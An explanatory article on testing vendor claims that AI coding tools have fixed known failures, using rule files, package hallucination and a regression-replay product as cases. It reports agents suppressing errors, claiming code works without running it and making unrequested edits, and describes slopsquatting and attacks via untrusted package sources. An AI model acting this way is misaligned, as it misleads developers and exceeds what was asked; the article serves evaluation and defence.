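# Testing claims that an AI coding tool has eliminated a known failure

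## Known failures of AI coding tools and claims to have fixed them

An AI coding tool writes and changes software in response to requests in ordinary language. Widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor. Developers complain of recurring faults in these tools, such as making changes nobody asked for or reporting that code works without having run it. Vendors sometimes announce that one of these faults no longer happens. This is an elimination claim, which is stronger than a claim that the fault has become rarer. "Vendor" here means anyone who makes or sells the model, tool or add-on, including an individual who gives away a text file.

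### Models, harnesses and agents

An AI coding tool is built around a model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code. The model takes in text and produces more text, but it cannot open a file or run a program by itself. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model and the instructions and checks that come with it, does this instead. It sends the model the developer's request along with a standing set of instructions called the system prompt. When the model's output includes a tool call, such as a request to read a file or run the project's tests, the harness carries out the call and adds the result to the model's next input. The programmer Simon Willison similarly describes Claude Code as a way for the model to "run tools in a loop" on the developer's own machine. A model working inside a harness over many steps is called an agent.

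The same request can give different results on different runs. A model produces its answer a fragment at a time. The software picks each fragment using probabilities the model assigns, usually with some randomness, and each pick affects the fragments that follow. In a chat this mostly changes the wording, but in an agent a different search term early on can turn up a different file and lead to a fix in a different place. The project has usually changed since the last run too, and the vendor may have altered the system prompt. A tool that fails in three trials out of ten (a trial is one run on one test case) will still give a clean demonstration seven times out of ten.

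A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare different tools on the same work. SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark, takes problems that users reported in real open-source projects and counts a problem as solved if the project's tests pass after the tool's change. The score is an average over many tasks, so it is a poor measure of any one fault. The tests may still pass if a tool fixes the bug but also rewrites three unrelated functions.

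### Two lists of failures

Once developers have met a fault often enough to recognise it, they name it as a failure mode, which is a recurring way in which a coding tool goes wrong. Some names come from systematic testing, and others from one person's complaint that many people find familiar.

In a study published in January 2026, DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five tools (Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit). The researchers asked for features one after another, as an ordinary user would, and recorded every failure, from small display bugs to crashes. They sorted the hundreds of failures into nine patterns.

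| Pattern | DAPLab's example |
|---|---|
| Presentation and interface | The user asks for a calendar in a grid and gets the days in one vertical line |
| State management | Dragging a task down a to-do list leaves the list in the wrong order |
| Business logic | A 10% discount meant for orders over $40 comes off single items over $40 |
| Data management | The agent updates a ticket using the wrong one of its two identifiers |
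| External services | The agent puts in a placeholder key, the call to the service fails, and the user sees canned text |
| Security | Ordinary users get answers drawn from a private codebase meant for administrators |
| Repeated code | The same set-up code appears in two functions |
| Codebase awareness and refactoring | The agent writes out a standard algorithm by hand although a library for it exists |
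| Exception and error handling | A request fails, but the screen goes on showing "Generating…" |

The DAPLab researchers particularly emphasize error handling. They found that the agents repeatedly suppressed errors to keep an application running, so neither the user nor the agent knew that anything had failed. They also argue that existing benchmarks miss much of this because they focus on unit tests, code written in one go or visual design, whereas people build an application over many rounds and its parts have to work together.

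In the study, DAPLab reported which failure patterns it had confirmed in each tool, but not how often each one occurred. The testing dates from November 2025, and Claude and Cline both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. A tester can therefore use the table to decide which failures to look for in a current tool, but not to determine whether the tool still has them.

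The other list comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who formerly led AI work at Tesla. On 26 January 2026, Karpathy posted notes on X about several weeks of programming with Claude. The same day, bigwheels (2026) linked to the post on the forum Hacker News in *A few random notes from Claude coding quite a bit*, and the discussion there reached 847 comments. A copy of that discussion on the site frontpage preserves the whole paragraph about failures. The separate summary *LLM Coding Notes* is consistent with that paragraph and gives the address of the original post.

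Karpathy wrote that the models' mistakes were no longer simple syntax errors but conceptual slips like those of a hasty junior developer. Most often, the models made a wrong assumption on the user's behalf and built on it without checking. According to Karpathy, they also didn't ask for clarification, point out inconsistencies or push back when they should. They overcomplicated code, writing 1,000 lines where 100 would do, and cut it down at once when challenged. They also sometimes changed or removed comments and code unrelated to the task. *Karpathy CLAUDE.md Skills* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an example in which a request for a one-line fix to a null check produced a 214-line change, with a renamed method and four unrelated refactors.

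Karpathy's complaints are one expert's impressions, without counts, and he still called the tools a huge net improvement. They describe how the agent behaved while building the application, whereas DAPLab's patterns mostly describe what is wrong with the finished product. The miscalculated discount in the table is a business logic error in DAPLab's terms, but it could also be a silent wrong assumption in Karpathy's if the agent had guessed what the rule meant.

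### The rule file and its numbers

Within a day of Karpathy's complaints, a developer proposed a fix. On 27 January Jiayuan Chang, who publishes as forrestchang, created a repository on the code-hosting site GitHub with a 65-line file named CLAUDE.md, based on the complaints. Claude Code reads a file with this name at the start of each session, and several other agents read a similar one named AGENTS.md. Such rule files hold a developer's instructions in plain text. The repository's name, andrej-karpathy-skills, led many people to think Karpathy had written the file. Agentpedia checked on 30 October 2026 and found that neither Karpathy nor Anthropic had published or endorsed it. By then 226,645 GitHub users had starred the repository, which is GitHub's form of bookmarking.

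MCP.Directory's *Karpathy's CLAUDE.md, Annotated (2026)* (2026) reproduces the text. It has four headings:

- "Think Before Coding": state assumptions, and ask when something is unclear.
- "Simplicity First": write no more code than the task needs.
- "Surgical Changes": leave alone any code that the request does not concern.
- "Goal-Driven Execution": turn the task into a check, such as a failing test, and work until it passes.

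Chang makes a modest claim for the rules, presenting them as guidelines "to reduce common LLM coding mistakes" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model these tools use) and warning that they favour caution over speed. Chang also lists signs that the rules are working, including questions that come before the coding instead of after a mistake, and fewer unnecessary changes.

The people who shared the file were less careful. In *Karpathy Skills*, weihaoqu promised "instant improvement" and rules that "fix the behavior directly". In *From 65% to 94% Claude Code Accuracy*, Tripathi wrote that the file fixes almost every problem people have with Claude Code, which is close to claiming that it eliminates every failure on Karpathy's list.

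The figure in the title of Tripathi's guide has no traceable origin. Tripathi attributes it to unnamed developers who measured accuracy on their own benchmark tasks, but doesn't give the number of tasks, the model version or a definition of accuracy. The guide's only source link leads to Chang's repository, which Agentpedia confirmed contains no measured results.

Mnilax (2026) gives another figure in *Karpathy's 4 CLAUDE.md rules cut Claude mistakes from 41% to 11%*, based on experience with 30 codebases. AI Architecture Hub's *12 Claude Code Rules Reduce Error Rate from 41% to 3%* reports that eight further rules brought the rate down to 3% over six weeks of testing. Architect's *How CLAUDE.md Cut Claude Code Errors from 41% to 3%*, which describes the same experiment, stresses that it was a personal one and not a general result. Claude Skills Guide's *Karpathy's 4 Principles in Your CLAUDE.md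 (2026)* (2026) says, without a source, that first-attempt accuracy rose from roughly 60% to 85–90%. Mnilax's error rates convert to nearly the same accuracy figures (59% and 89%), so the two may not be independent. Tripathi's numbers, converted to error rates, show a fall from 35% to 6% and match neither.

After listing the failures, Karpathy noted that all of this happened despite "a few simple attempts to fix it via instructions" in CLAUDE.md. That sentence is missing from Tripathi's guide and from the passages of Chang's introduction to the repository that MCP.Directory reproduces. It does not prove that Chang's file fails, since Karpathy's instructions may have been worse. But the file carries Karpathy's name, and Karpathy reported that the same kind of remedy had not worked.

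The closest thing to a controlled test came in April 2026, in Zhenylenko's *Karpathy skills on OpenClaw*. Zhenylenko had three agents (Claude Code, Codex and Auggie) each attempt 40 medium-sized changes from the open-source project OpenClaw, with and without about 2,500 characters of rules under the same four headings. Each configuration ran six times, and a model scored the results from −1 to 1.

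| Change when the rules were added | Auggie | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Correctness | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Avoiding unrequested documentation | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| Cost | −3% | −10% | −8% |

With the rules, the agents cost less to run and wrote less unrequested documentation. Their code did not improve, and Claude Code's got slightly worse. Zhenylenko compares that drop to switching from Anthropic's Opus model to its smaller Sonnet.

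Zhenylenko works for Augment, which sells Auggie, and the one agent whose quality fell is a competitor's. The project's existing AGENTS.md was already about 18,000 characters long, so the experiment measured what the rules add to a long set of instructions. On a second project, whose instructions already overlapped heavily with the rules, Zhenylenko found no significant difference. The scoring also didn't include whether an agent asked before guessing, which was Karpathy's main complaint. Even so, a 29-point jump in accuracy should have been visible in the correctness scores, and no improvement appeared. The evidence so far supports only a small part of the promotion, the claim about unrequested work, and does not support the 94% figure.

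### What is supposed to have done the fixing

Chang's file is an add-on that a developer places on top of a finished tool. Vendors also credit fixes to a new model or a change in the harness. A tester needs to know which of these supposedly fixed the failure in order to change that part and keep the others the same.

Boris Cherny, who built Claude Code, is betting that a feared flood of sloppy AI output will not come, because the model will get better at writing clean code and repairing existing code. addyo, who quotes him in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, agrees that overcomplicated and dead code become less of a problem as models improve, but expects some of it to remain. addyo also reports that the faults Karpathy listed persist despite system prompts and CLAUDE.md instructions. A claim about a model can be tested by running the old and new models in the same harness on the same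 tasks.

Vendors rarely make it easy to tell whether a change to the model or to the harness fixed a fault. Vonk (2026) reports in *Delete your CLAUDE.md every six months* that when the model Opus 5 arrived, Cherny's team deleted more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt and nothing broke. A developer who saw a fault disappear that week could not have told from using the product whether the new model or the shorter prompt was responsible. Claims about the harness can also concern a single feature, which a tester can switch on and off while keeping the model the same. For example, Karpathy noted that things got better in plan mode, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before it edits anything.

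An add-on is the easiest of these to test, because anyone can delete a text file and run the task again. Its effect still depends on the tool it is added to. Zhenylenko suggests that the rules may have hurt Claude Code because its system prompt was already restrictive. This is a guess, but it would explain why Auggie, which runs on the same model, did not get worse. Results can also go out of date. Vonk reports that Cherny advises deleting CLAUDE.md every six months and seeing what happens.

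### The cost of a wrong verdict

A tester can believe a false claim or dismiss a true one. The main danger of believing a false claim is that people stop looking for the failure. DAPLab's researchers say that agents introduce silent bugs, where the application appears to work and the cause is hard to isolate by the time the fault surfaces. A developer who thinks that agents no longer suppress errors has no reason to check the log for them. Many developers already check inconsistently. addyo cites a survey in which only 48% of developers consistently checked AI-assisted code before committing it.

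Dismissing a true claim does less harm on any given day than accepting a false one, but the harm lasts until the team revises its conclusion. Karpathy's views show how quickly such a conclusion can go out of date. Willison records that in October 2025 Karpathy had found Claude Code and Codex "net unhelpful" for a project called nanochat. In February 2026 Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". (Both statements predate Karpathy's move to Anthropic, on 19 May 2026 according to 机器之心's *大神Karpathy用Claude的方式，原来是这样的？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press.) A team that tried the tools in October and kept to its conclusion would have continued doing by hand, or supervising line by line, work that an agent could by then do.

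Old judgments about a tool's faults also accumulate in rule files. Vonk's two instruction files for Claude Code had grown to 413 lines and just over 5,100 words. Every line in the project file had been added because of some past misbehaviour, and Vonk had never removed one. Anthropic points out that Claude Code loads every line of a CLAUDE.md on every request, so a warning about a fault that no longer exists still takes up context each time.

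Whether it is worse to wrongly believe a claimed fix or to wrongly doubt it depends on the failure and on what the team does with its belief. A team that wrongly believes a tool has stopped duplicating helper functions will have some tidying to do later. The same mistake about exposed passwords or access rights can give strangers access to customers' data, so a team can reasonably accept months of unnecessary checking to avoid it. Tripathi estimates that installing Chang's file takes 30 seconds, and a developer who installs it and still reads every change risks very little, whether or not the 94% figure is accurate.

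## Restating the claim so that a test could refute it

A tester can't check an announcement that a failure is "solved" without knowing which version of the product and what kind of work it covers, and how many failures would refute it. The tester therefore rewrites the announcement as a claim that some possible result would show to be false. The tester starts from the vendor's own wording, on a product page or in release notes, because people who repeat a claim tend to strengthen it, as they did with Chang's rule file.

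Package hallucination is a useful example because researchers have measured it since 2024 and vendors now offer protection against it. Most software relies on packages, which are bundles of other people's code that developers install from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). A model hallucinates a package when it names one that does not exist. An attacker can exploit this by registering a malicious package under the invented name, which is called slopsquatting.

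DepScope, a small vendor, runs a free lookup service that an agent can consult before it suggests a package. On the page for its *Hallucination Benchmark*, DepScope promises that the service "will intercept every hallucinated package before npm install".

### Seven things to fix

| What to fix | What DepScope's wording leaves open | One way to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The failure | Whether "intercept" means warning the agent or stopping the installation | The agent gives an install command for a name that is not in the registry at that moment |
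| The product version | Which agent and which model | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the service as it stood on a given date |
| The settings | Whether the agent has to consult the service | Service connected, everything else at its default |
| The kind of work | Whether the user names a package or describes a need | The user supplies an invented npm name and asks how to install it |
| The comparison | What would have happened without the service | The same requests with the service disconnected |
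| The unit counted | Requests, packages or sessions | One trial, meaning one request in a fresh session |
| The rate claimed | "Every" implies no failures at all | No failure in any trial |

The full claim is now: "When a user asks Claude Code for the command to install an npm package that does not exist, Claude Code sometimes supplies one without the service, but never does in any trial with the service connected." The tester records the model, date and settings with the claim. A single install command for a nonexistent npm package, supplied with the service connected, would refute it.

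In DepScope's own published test, *I benchmarked 10 LLMs on slopsquatting*, Rubino gave ten models 30 invented package names, once with the service and once without. Without it, the models supplied an install command in 0% to 87% of trials, depending on the model. With it, they supplied one in 2 of 299 trials, both times after the service had reported that the package did not exist.

Those two trials refute DepScope's claim under some restatements but not others. Neither involved npm (one package was for the language Julia, the other for PHP), so they don't refute the literal claim about npm, which was tested on at most four npm names per model. If the claim extends to the other registries that DepScope covers, and "intercept" means stopping the command, it is false. If "intercept" only means issuing a correct warning, DepScope did so both times. A tester who chooses between these readings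 after seeing the results can choose the verdict, so the claim has to be restated before the test.

The definition of the failure can change the measured rate by several percentage points. Researchers usually extract the package names from a model's answer and look each one up in a registry. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) showed that this method counts modules that come with the language, such as Python's `math`, as hallucinations, because no registry lists them. For Python, the error reached 9.4 percentage points. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) corrected a different mistake. Python code often imports a package under a different name from the one used to install it, and Churilov's earlier figures had counted some of these correct imports as hallucinations. Fixing this and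 several smaller errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. A vendor that tightened its definition between two releases could report a similar fall without changing the product.

A tester needs a record of the version and settings that actually ran. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, Codex CLI ran its default model instead of the one fixed in the plan. The harness also matters. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) gave agents projects whose set-up instructions pointed to an untrusted package source. With the same model, one harness caught the problem in 10 of 10 runs and another in 9 of 30. When the researchers moved the untrusted source from the local machine to an outside web address, the difference between harnesses reversed. A claim established in one harness therefore needs a new test in another.

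The kind of work can matter even more than the harness. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 300 requests and let it retry whenever a detector flagged a package. After the retry, the detector still flagged packages in 73% of the 30 most adversarial requests, but in none of 20 data-engineering requests. In a test from *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user on a deadline asked for help with an npm package that does not exist, and 16 of 17 models went along with the request. A tool could stop inventing package names and still fail when the user supplies an invented one.

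The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. Among the five models that Churilov tested, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented packages among those it mentioned (5.02%) but the lowest share of answers containing one (2.15%). The second figure is low mainly because the model declined or returned no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented package.

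Counting failures per broad unit, such as the pull request (a proposed set of changes to a project), can also hide how rarely the tool had a chance to fail. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that only 1.3% of pull requests written by agents added a new library. If each of those added one library and 5% of the libraries were made up, the failure would appear in only about one pull request in 1,500. The failure rate per new library would still be 5%.

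The rate is often the vaguest part of a vendor's claim. "Virtually eliminated" has no number in it. If the vendor won't supply one, the tester has to choose a limit that matters to the team and record it as the tester's own.

### Four grades of claim

Once the other parts are fixed, the rate claimed belongs to one of four grades.

| Grade | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible by design | "The tool cannot give an install command for a package outside its list" | One such command, within the scope claimed |
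| Below a stated rate | "Fewer than 1 in 100 packages it names are invented" | Enough results to show that the true rate is 1 in 100 or higher |
| Less frequent than before | "It invents fewer packages than the last version" | Both versions run on the same tasks, with results precise enough to rule out a fall |
| Not seen in our tests | "It invented no packages in our 500 trials" | An invented package in the records of those 500 trials |

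One occurrence of the failure refutes a claim that it is impossible, but is compatible with a rate below 1%. "Not seen in our tests" is the hardest claim to refute and the least informative. It describes only trials that have already happened, so a user who meets the failure the next day has not contradicted it. How strongly a set of trials with no failures supports a low rate can be calculated, and depends mostly on the number of trials.

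"Solved" can mean any of the four. A vendor typically has evidence that the failure didn't appear in its tests, or appeared less often, while a reader takes the word to mean that the failure can no longer happen. On its product page, DepScope makes a promise about "every" package, but Rubino's results support only the claim that the failure is less frequent than before. For the Claude models, other tools may account for part of that improvement, because Rubino switched off all the agent's tools in the trials without the service.

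A paper's summary can also omit conditions stated in its body. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces its system as the first capable of "fundamentally eliminating package hallucinations", but its discussion limits that claim. The guarantee depends on a correct and complete list of packages, and the tested implementation covers only names that follow `pip install` in a chat answer. It does not cover agents or the files in which projects usually list their dependencies. The narrower claim is still strong, and a tester should evaluate it separately from the one in the summary.

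When an announcement fits more than one grade, it makes sense to test the strongest version an ordinary reader would take from it, and then report which weaker versions still hold. DepScope's service may be worth installing even though "every" is too strong.

### Mechanical blocks and tendencies

Only a mechanical block that works regardless of what the model does can support a claim that a failure is impossible. Training and instructions give the model a tendency to avoid the failure, and measurement is the only way to find out how strong that tendency is.

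When PackMonitor detects the start of an install command in the model's output, it blocks any package name that is not on a list of 706,618 PyPI names. It sets the model's probability to zero for every next fragment of text that could not lead to a listed name, and it allows the name to end only where a listed name ends.

Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor on five small models released in 2023 and 2024. Without it, between 3.25% and 8.39% of the packages the models named were invented, and with it none were. They also tested two models that other researchers had retrained to avoid invented packages. On a different set of tasks, retraining cut those models' rates from 16.14% to 2.66% and from 26.28% to 10.27%, so the failure was rarer but still possible. PackMonitor's zero rate follows from how it is built, so more trials of the same kind add little, and testing time is better spent looking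 for routes that the block doesn't cover.

A rule file makes an agent more likely to comply but does not guarantee it, even when the file uses words like "never". In the file tested in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, one rule told agents to add a safeguard against processing the same request twice, which turned out to conflict with a second rule telling them to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents followed the second rule. Codex CLI followed the first, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. This shows that the same text can produce different behaviour in different agents. It does not prove that Codex CLI chose wrongly, because the hidden tests reflect the author's own reading of the rules.

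Replacing instructions with automatic checks helps, but a check does not necessarily prevent a violation. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites a system called ContextCov, which converts written instructions into checks that a computer can run. Compliance rose from 67.0% to 88.3%, so more than one case in ten still did not comply.

Blocks can also fail without anyone noticing. Claude Code lets developers attach a hook, a script that runs at a set point, such as before the agent runs a command. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that the hook can stop the command by exiting with code 2. If the script is missing or takes too long, Claude Code shows a notice and runs the command anyway, so a typo in the script's path turns the protection off. To test the block, a tester should request the forbidden action, try it by another route, and then remove the script and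 try again.

In Rubino's test, DepScope's service only advised the models, which could see its verdict and ignore it. Rubino recommends having agents get their install commands from the service, which returns no command for a name it cannot find. This would block an install only if the agent also had no way to write and run its own commands.

### Package hallucination since 2024

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of how often models name packages that don't exist. The researchers used 16 models to generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript, from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow and tasks written by a model. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

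Churilov tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on the same prompts and found failure rates of 3.63% to 5.02%. The best model in the 2024 study had a rate of 3.59%. On this measure the leading models had barely improved, although the one open model in the group had caught up with the commercial ones. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the prompts had been public since January 2025 and the newer models may have seen them in training.

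These figures describe models answering without tools. An agent can search the web or try an installation, so its rate needs separate measurement. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* compared plain models with Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor connected to live lookups. The agents invented about half as many packages as the plain models, and Cursor with lookups invented the fewest, but none eliminated the failure. The comparison probably overstates the agents' advantage, because TrendAI ran them only on the ten tasks, out of 100, where the plain models had done worst, and some of those bad scores would have improved on a second attempt anyway.

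*Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026), a study of attacks on agents, provides a more recent baseline. With an ordinary instruction file and no attack, Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenHands installed invented packages at rates below 3.5%. These rates are low, but they would refute a claim of zero for those versions.

Agents also invent other kinds of names. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, asked agents to recommend skills, which are small bundles of instructions that users download to teach an agent a task. On average, 36.9% of the distinct names they recommended did not exist, even though the agents could search the web. Their searches found pages about the words in a name, and the agents took those pages as confirmation that the skill existed. AI tools also invent version numbers. The software company Sonatype found that 27.75% of AI recommendations for upgrading a package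 named a version that did not exist, according to SD Times. In Sonatype's later tests of newer models, the figure was about 1 in 16, according to Compare the Cloud. A vendor could eliminate invented packages without fixing either of these problems.

### What a registry lookup leaves open

Suppose a vendor adds a check that looks up every package in the registry and blocks any that are missing. If the check covers every route to installation, the vendor can truthfully say that the agent never installs a package that does not exist. But installing a nonexistent package would have failed anyway, with an error message. The danger arises when the agent invents a name that an attacker has already registered. The check passes that package, and the attacker's code can run during installation.

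Spracklen and colleagues raised this objection in 2024, and TrendAI warns that simple PyPI lookups give "a false sense of security". PackMonitor has the same gap if its list is a copy of the public registry, because each refresh would also add any malicious packages registered since the last one.

People install packages under names that AI models invented. Willison (2024) describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado noticed models repeatedly recommending `huggingface-cli`, a slightly wrong name for a real package. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. In January 2026, the security researcher Charlie Eriksen claimed another invented name, `react-codeshift`. According to Aikido, Eriksen's employer, the name had spread through a set of AI-written skills, and agents were already trying to run the package.

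How often a lookup would let through a harmful package is harder to estimate. In Raj and Sahu's tests, half of the 179 package names their detector flagged already existed on PyPI, so a lookup alone would have passed them. Those packages were not necessarily malicious, because the detector relied mainly on how many maintainers a package had and whether it linked to a GitHub page, which can also make a neglected but harmless package look suspicious.

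Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 names the models had invented gained a registered package within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Attacks of this kind seem to be uncommon, but one registration can reach many people because all five models invented the same 104 names.

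A team that cares about the danger needs to test a different claim, such as "the agent never installs a package that we have not approved". A block can enforce that with a list of approved packages, but someone must review each new one. Bagmar and Saraf tried a less restrictive check that examined the name, source and version of each package before any of its code could run. It closed most, but not all, of the gap they had found.

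### Errors that show up when the code runs

Some developers think invented code is a minor problem. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argues that an invented method (a named operation that the package doesn't provide) causes an error as soon as the code runs, so the developer, or an agent that runs its own code, can notice and fix it. He considers mistakes that produce no error worse.

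The argument works well for invented methods in code the agent runs. If the agent calls a method that doesn't exist, sees the error and replaces the call a few seconds later, the developer has lost very little. A sensible restatement would therefore cover only the invented methods that remain in the finished code.

Some invented methods will remain. One that is called only when a payment fails may go unnoticed until then. An agent may also suppress the error, as DAPLab's researchers repeatedly saw agents do. Willison warns that code that runs without errors may still do the wrong thing, and tells developers to test it by hand.

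The argument does not apply to an invented package that an attacker has registered. The package installs successfully, and if the attacker has also supplied working versions of the methods that the generated code calls, the program runs normally. The malicious code may already have run by the time a developer tests the program.

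## Judging the evidence a vendor publishes

Once a claim is precise enough to refute, the tester can compare it with the evidence the vendor has already published. This takes much less work than running new trials, and it often shows that one part of the claim is well supported and another part has no evidence.

### Five kinds of evidence

The kinds of evidence in this table run from weakest to strongest.

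| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The tool avoided the failure at least once | How often it does so, and how many attempts the vendor discarded |
| Testimonial | Someone was satisfied | Whether that person looked for the failure |
| Vendor benchmark | How often the failure occurred on a fixed set of tasks | Whether the vendor picked tasks or a comparison that favour the product |
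| Detailed model report | The method, the failures that remain and the results that went badly | Whether someone with no stake in the product would get the same results |
| Outside replication | Whether the result holds for an independent tester | Whether it holds on other tasks and in later versions |

Curtail sells a testing product called ReGrade, which records the requests that reach a web service, replays them against a new version of the service and lists what changed in the responses. In a demonstration on its product page, *ReGrade*, Curtail gave Claude Code the same two known bugs in two separate sessions. The session with ReGrade's tools took 3 minutes 41 seconds and cost $2.02. The other session, which had only raw replay of the traffic, took 11 minutes 56 seconds and cost $3.57. A second pair of sessions might have widened or reversed the gap.

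Testimonials are weaker evidence than they look when the person giving them has a stake in the product or isn't named. In Curtail's *AI-Generated Code Safety and Security*, the company's own chief executive calls ReGrade "essential for creating higher quality and safer AI-generated code." Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) cites unnamed testers who found that the new models communicate more clearly than their predecessors. A reader can't tell how many testers there were, or whether any of them checked the models' descriptions of their work against the work itself.

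A benchmark at least produces a rate, and a detailed model report adds the context needed to interpret it. AI companies publish such reports, called system cards, when they release a model, and the good ones include results that reflect badly on the company. Outside replication is the strongest evidence if it repeats the same measurement. A careful outside test of some other behaviour neither supports nor weakens the claim.

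The order ranks kinds of evidence, so individual cases can be exceptions. For example, a vendor's benchmark with public data and scoring scripts may be better evidence than a hasty test by a stranger.

### What a vendor has to disclose

An outsider can check a published result only if the vendor discloses:

- how it defines the failure, and how the detector (whatever decides whether a trial contains the failure) applies that definition
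- which versions of the model, harness and add-on it ran, with their settings and the dates
- the tasks, and how it chose them
- everything that each group of trials received, including extra text in the prompt
- the number of trials in each group, and any it left out
- the results for every model it tested, including those that got worse
- who ran the test, who paid for it and what they stand to gain
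- the agents' actual output and the scoring scripts

Vendors most often leave out the last items on the list, the output and scripts. These matter because without them an outsider can repeat the experiment but can't find a mistake in the original scoring. The 94% accuracy figure attached to Chang's rule file meets almost none of the list's requirements.

### Curtail's claim of zero

Curtail's *AI coding hallucinations* (2026), last updated on 5 November, claims that ReGrade cuts AI coding hallucinations by over 86% on the typical model and that they "dropped to zero" for 31 of the 88 models tested. The second figure is close to an elimination claim. Curtail also publishes a good deal about its method, so a reader can check the claims in detail.

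Curtail uses "hallucination" in an unusual sense, to mean an unintended change to working code that the agent was not asked to modify. This is close to Karpathy's complaint about unrelated edits. Its result of zero hallucinations is therefore not evidence about whether the agent invents packages.

The measurement is narrower than the definition. After each trial, Curtail replays recorded requests against the program the agent has edited, compares the responses with those of a correct version, and counts the differences that fall outside the assigned bugs. It then removes the agent's edits one at a time to find which edit caused each difference, so that one mistake with nine visible effects counts once. The procedure is careful and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code, but it counts an edit only if the edit changes the response to a recorded request. An agent could delete a comment,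 rename a method and rewrite three unrelated functions, and still score zero if the responses stayed the same.

All 2,179 trials in the main comparisons use one task. Curtail's *More bugs fixed* (2026) describes it as a Python benchmark called DriftBench, with 18 planted bugs in about 1,800 lines of working code. The benchmark also has about 300,000 lines of padding, but Curtail told the agents which eight files to inspect, so they did not have to search a large codebase. Testing many models on the same 18 bugs shows that the effect isn't limited to one model, but not that it carries over to another project. Curtail warns readers not to treat the number of models as a number of independent deployments.

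#### Trials per model

The number of trials behind each result varies widely. An arm is a group of trials run under the same conditions, here with or without ReGrade.

| Model | Unintended changes per trial without ReGrade | With ReGrade | Trials in the smaller arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.27 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.67 | 0 | 30 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.70 | 0 | 18 |
| Muse Wonder | 3.67 | 0 | 3 |
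| GPT-5.4 | 3.16 | 0.24 | 31 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2.75 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.33 | 1.67 | 3 |

GPT-6 Astra went from about seven unintended changes per trial to none in 30 trials. That drop is far too large to be luck, but 30 clean trials are still compatible with a failure in roughly one trial in ten. Three clean trials are much weaker evidence, and the results for at least four of the 31 models on the list are based on three trials per arm: Muse Wonder, Kimi K3.1 Pro, MiniMax M3.1 Flash and Reflection Beam 1.0.

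A model could easily get onto the list by chance. Muse Spark 1.1 had a rate of 0.33, or one unintended change in three trials. If that were its true rate, and the changes occurred independently, it would produce three clean trials about 37% of the time. Curtail selected the 31 models because they scored zero, so the list includes models that scored zero by chance as well as models that improved. The other 57 models either still made unintended changes or could not be scored.

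In a separate set of five comparisons, where both arms used the same hosting provider, Nemotron 3 Ultra's total rose from four unintended changes in three trials to five with ReGrade. One extra change proves very little, and Curtail rightly notes that three trials per arm do not establish a stable effect. The same caution applies to a zero from three trials. Nemotron also fixed far more bugs with ReGrade (15 per trial instead of 4.33), so although its total rose, its unintended changes per bug fixed fell by almost two-thirds.

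#### What the aided agents received

In the aided arm, the agent's first prompt included a report of about 5,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) that listed, field by field, how the buggy program's responses differed from the correct program's. The unaided agents had to find the bugs by reading code. An agent told what is broken has less reason to change working code, which could explain much of the fall in unintended changes.

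A team that has recordings of a good version can have this advantage too, but the results are unusually easy to interpret on DriftBench, where a difference from the correct version points to something that needs fixing. In ordinary work, a developer has usually asked for some of the differences, and the report would mix these with the unwanted ones.

The agents also received the report before they edited anything, so it could describe the planted bugs but not any damage the agents did later. Curtail presents ReGrade mainly as a way to inspect a changed version before release. Testing that use would mean running the comparison after the agent had finished and measuring how much of the agent's damage the report exposed.

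Curtail checked whether any text of the same length would have helped. Five models made ten attempts each with no extra text, with random tokens, with unrelated source code and with the real report. On average, they fixed about eight more bugs with the report than under any other condition. The check was worth making because random tokens alone raised the number of bugs GPT-5.5 fixed from 12.3 to 15.2. Curtail's published results cover bugs fixed but not unintended changes.

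None of the agents in these experiments received the output of ordinary regression tests, which check that a program still does what it did before. Curtail argues that tests miss changes in behaviour. In a separate experiment on another benchmark, 191 of 548 patches that passed every functional test still altered the program's behaviour. This is good evidence that those tests had gaps, but it doesn't show that ReGrade's report helped the agents more than a regression test written to cover the gaps would have.

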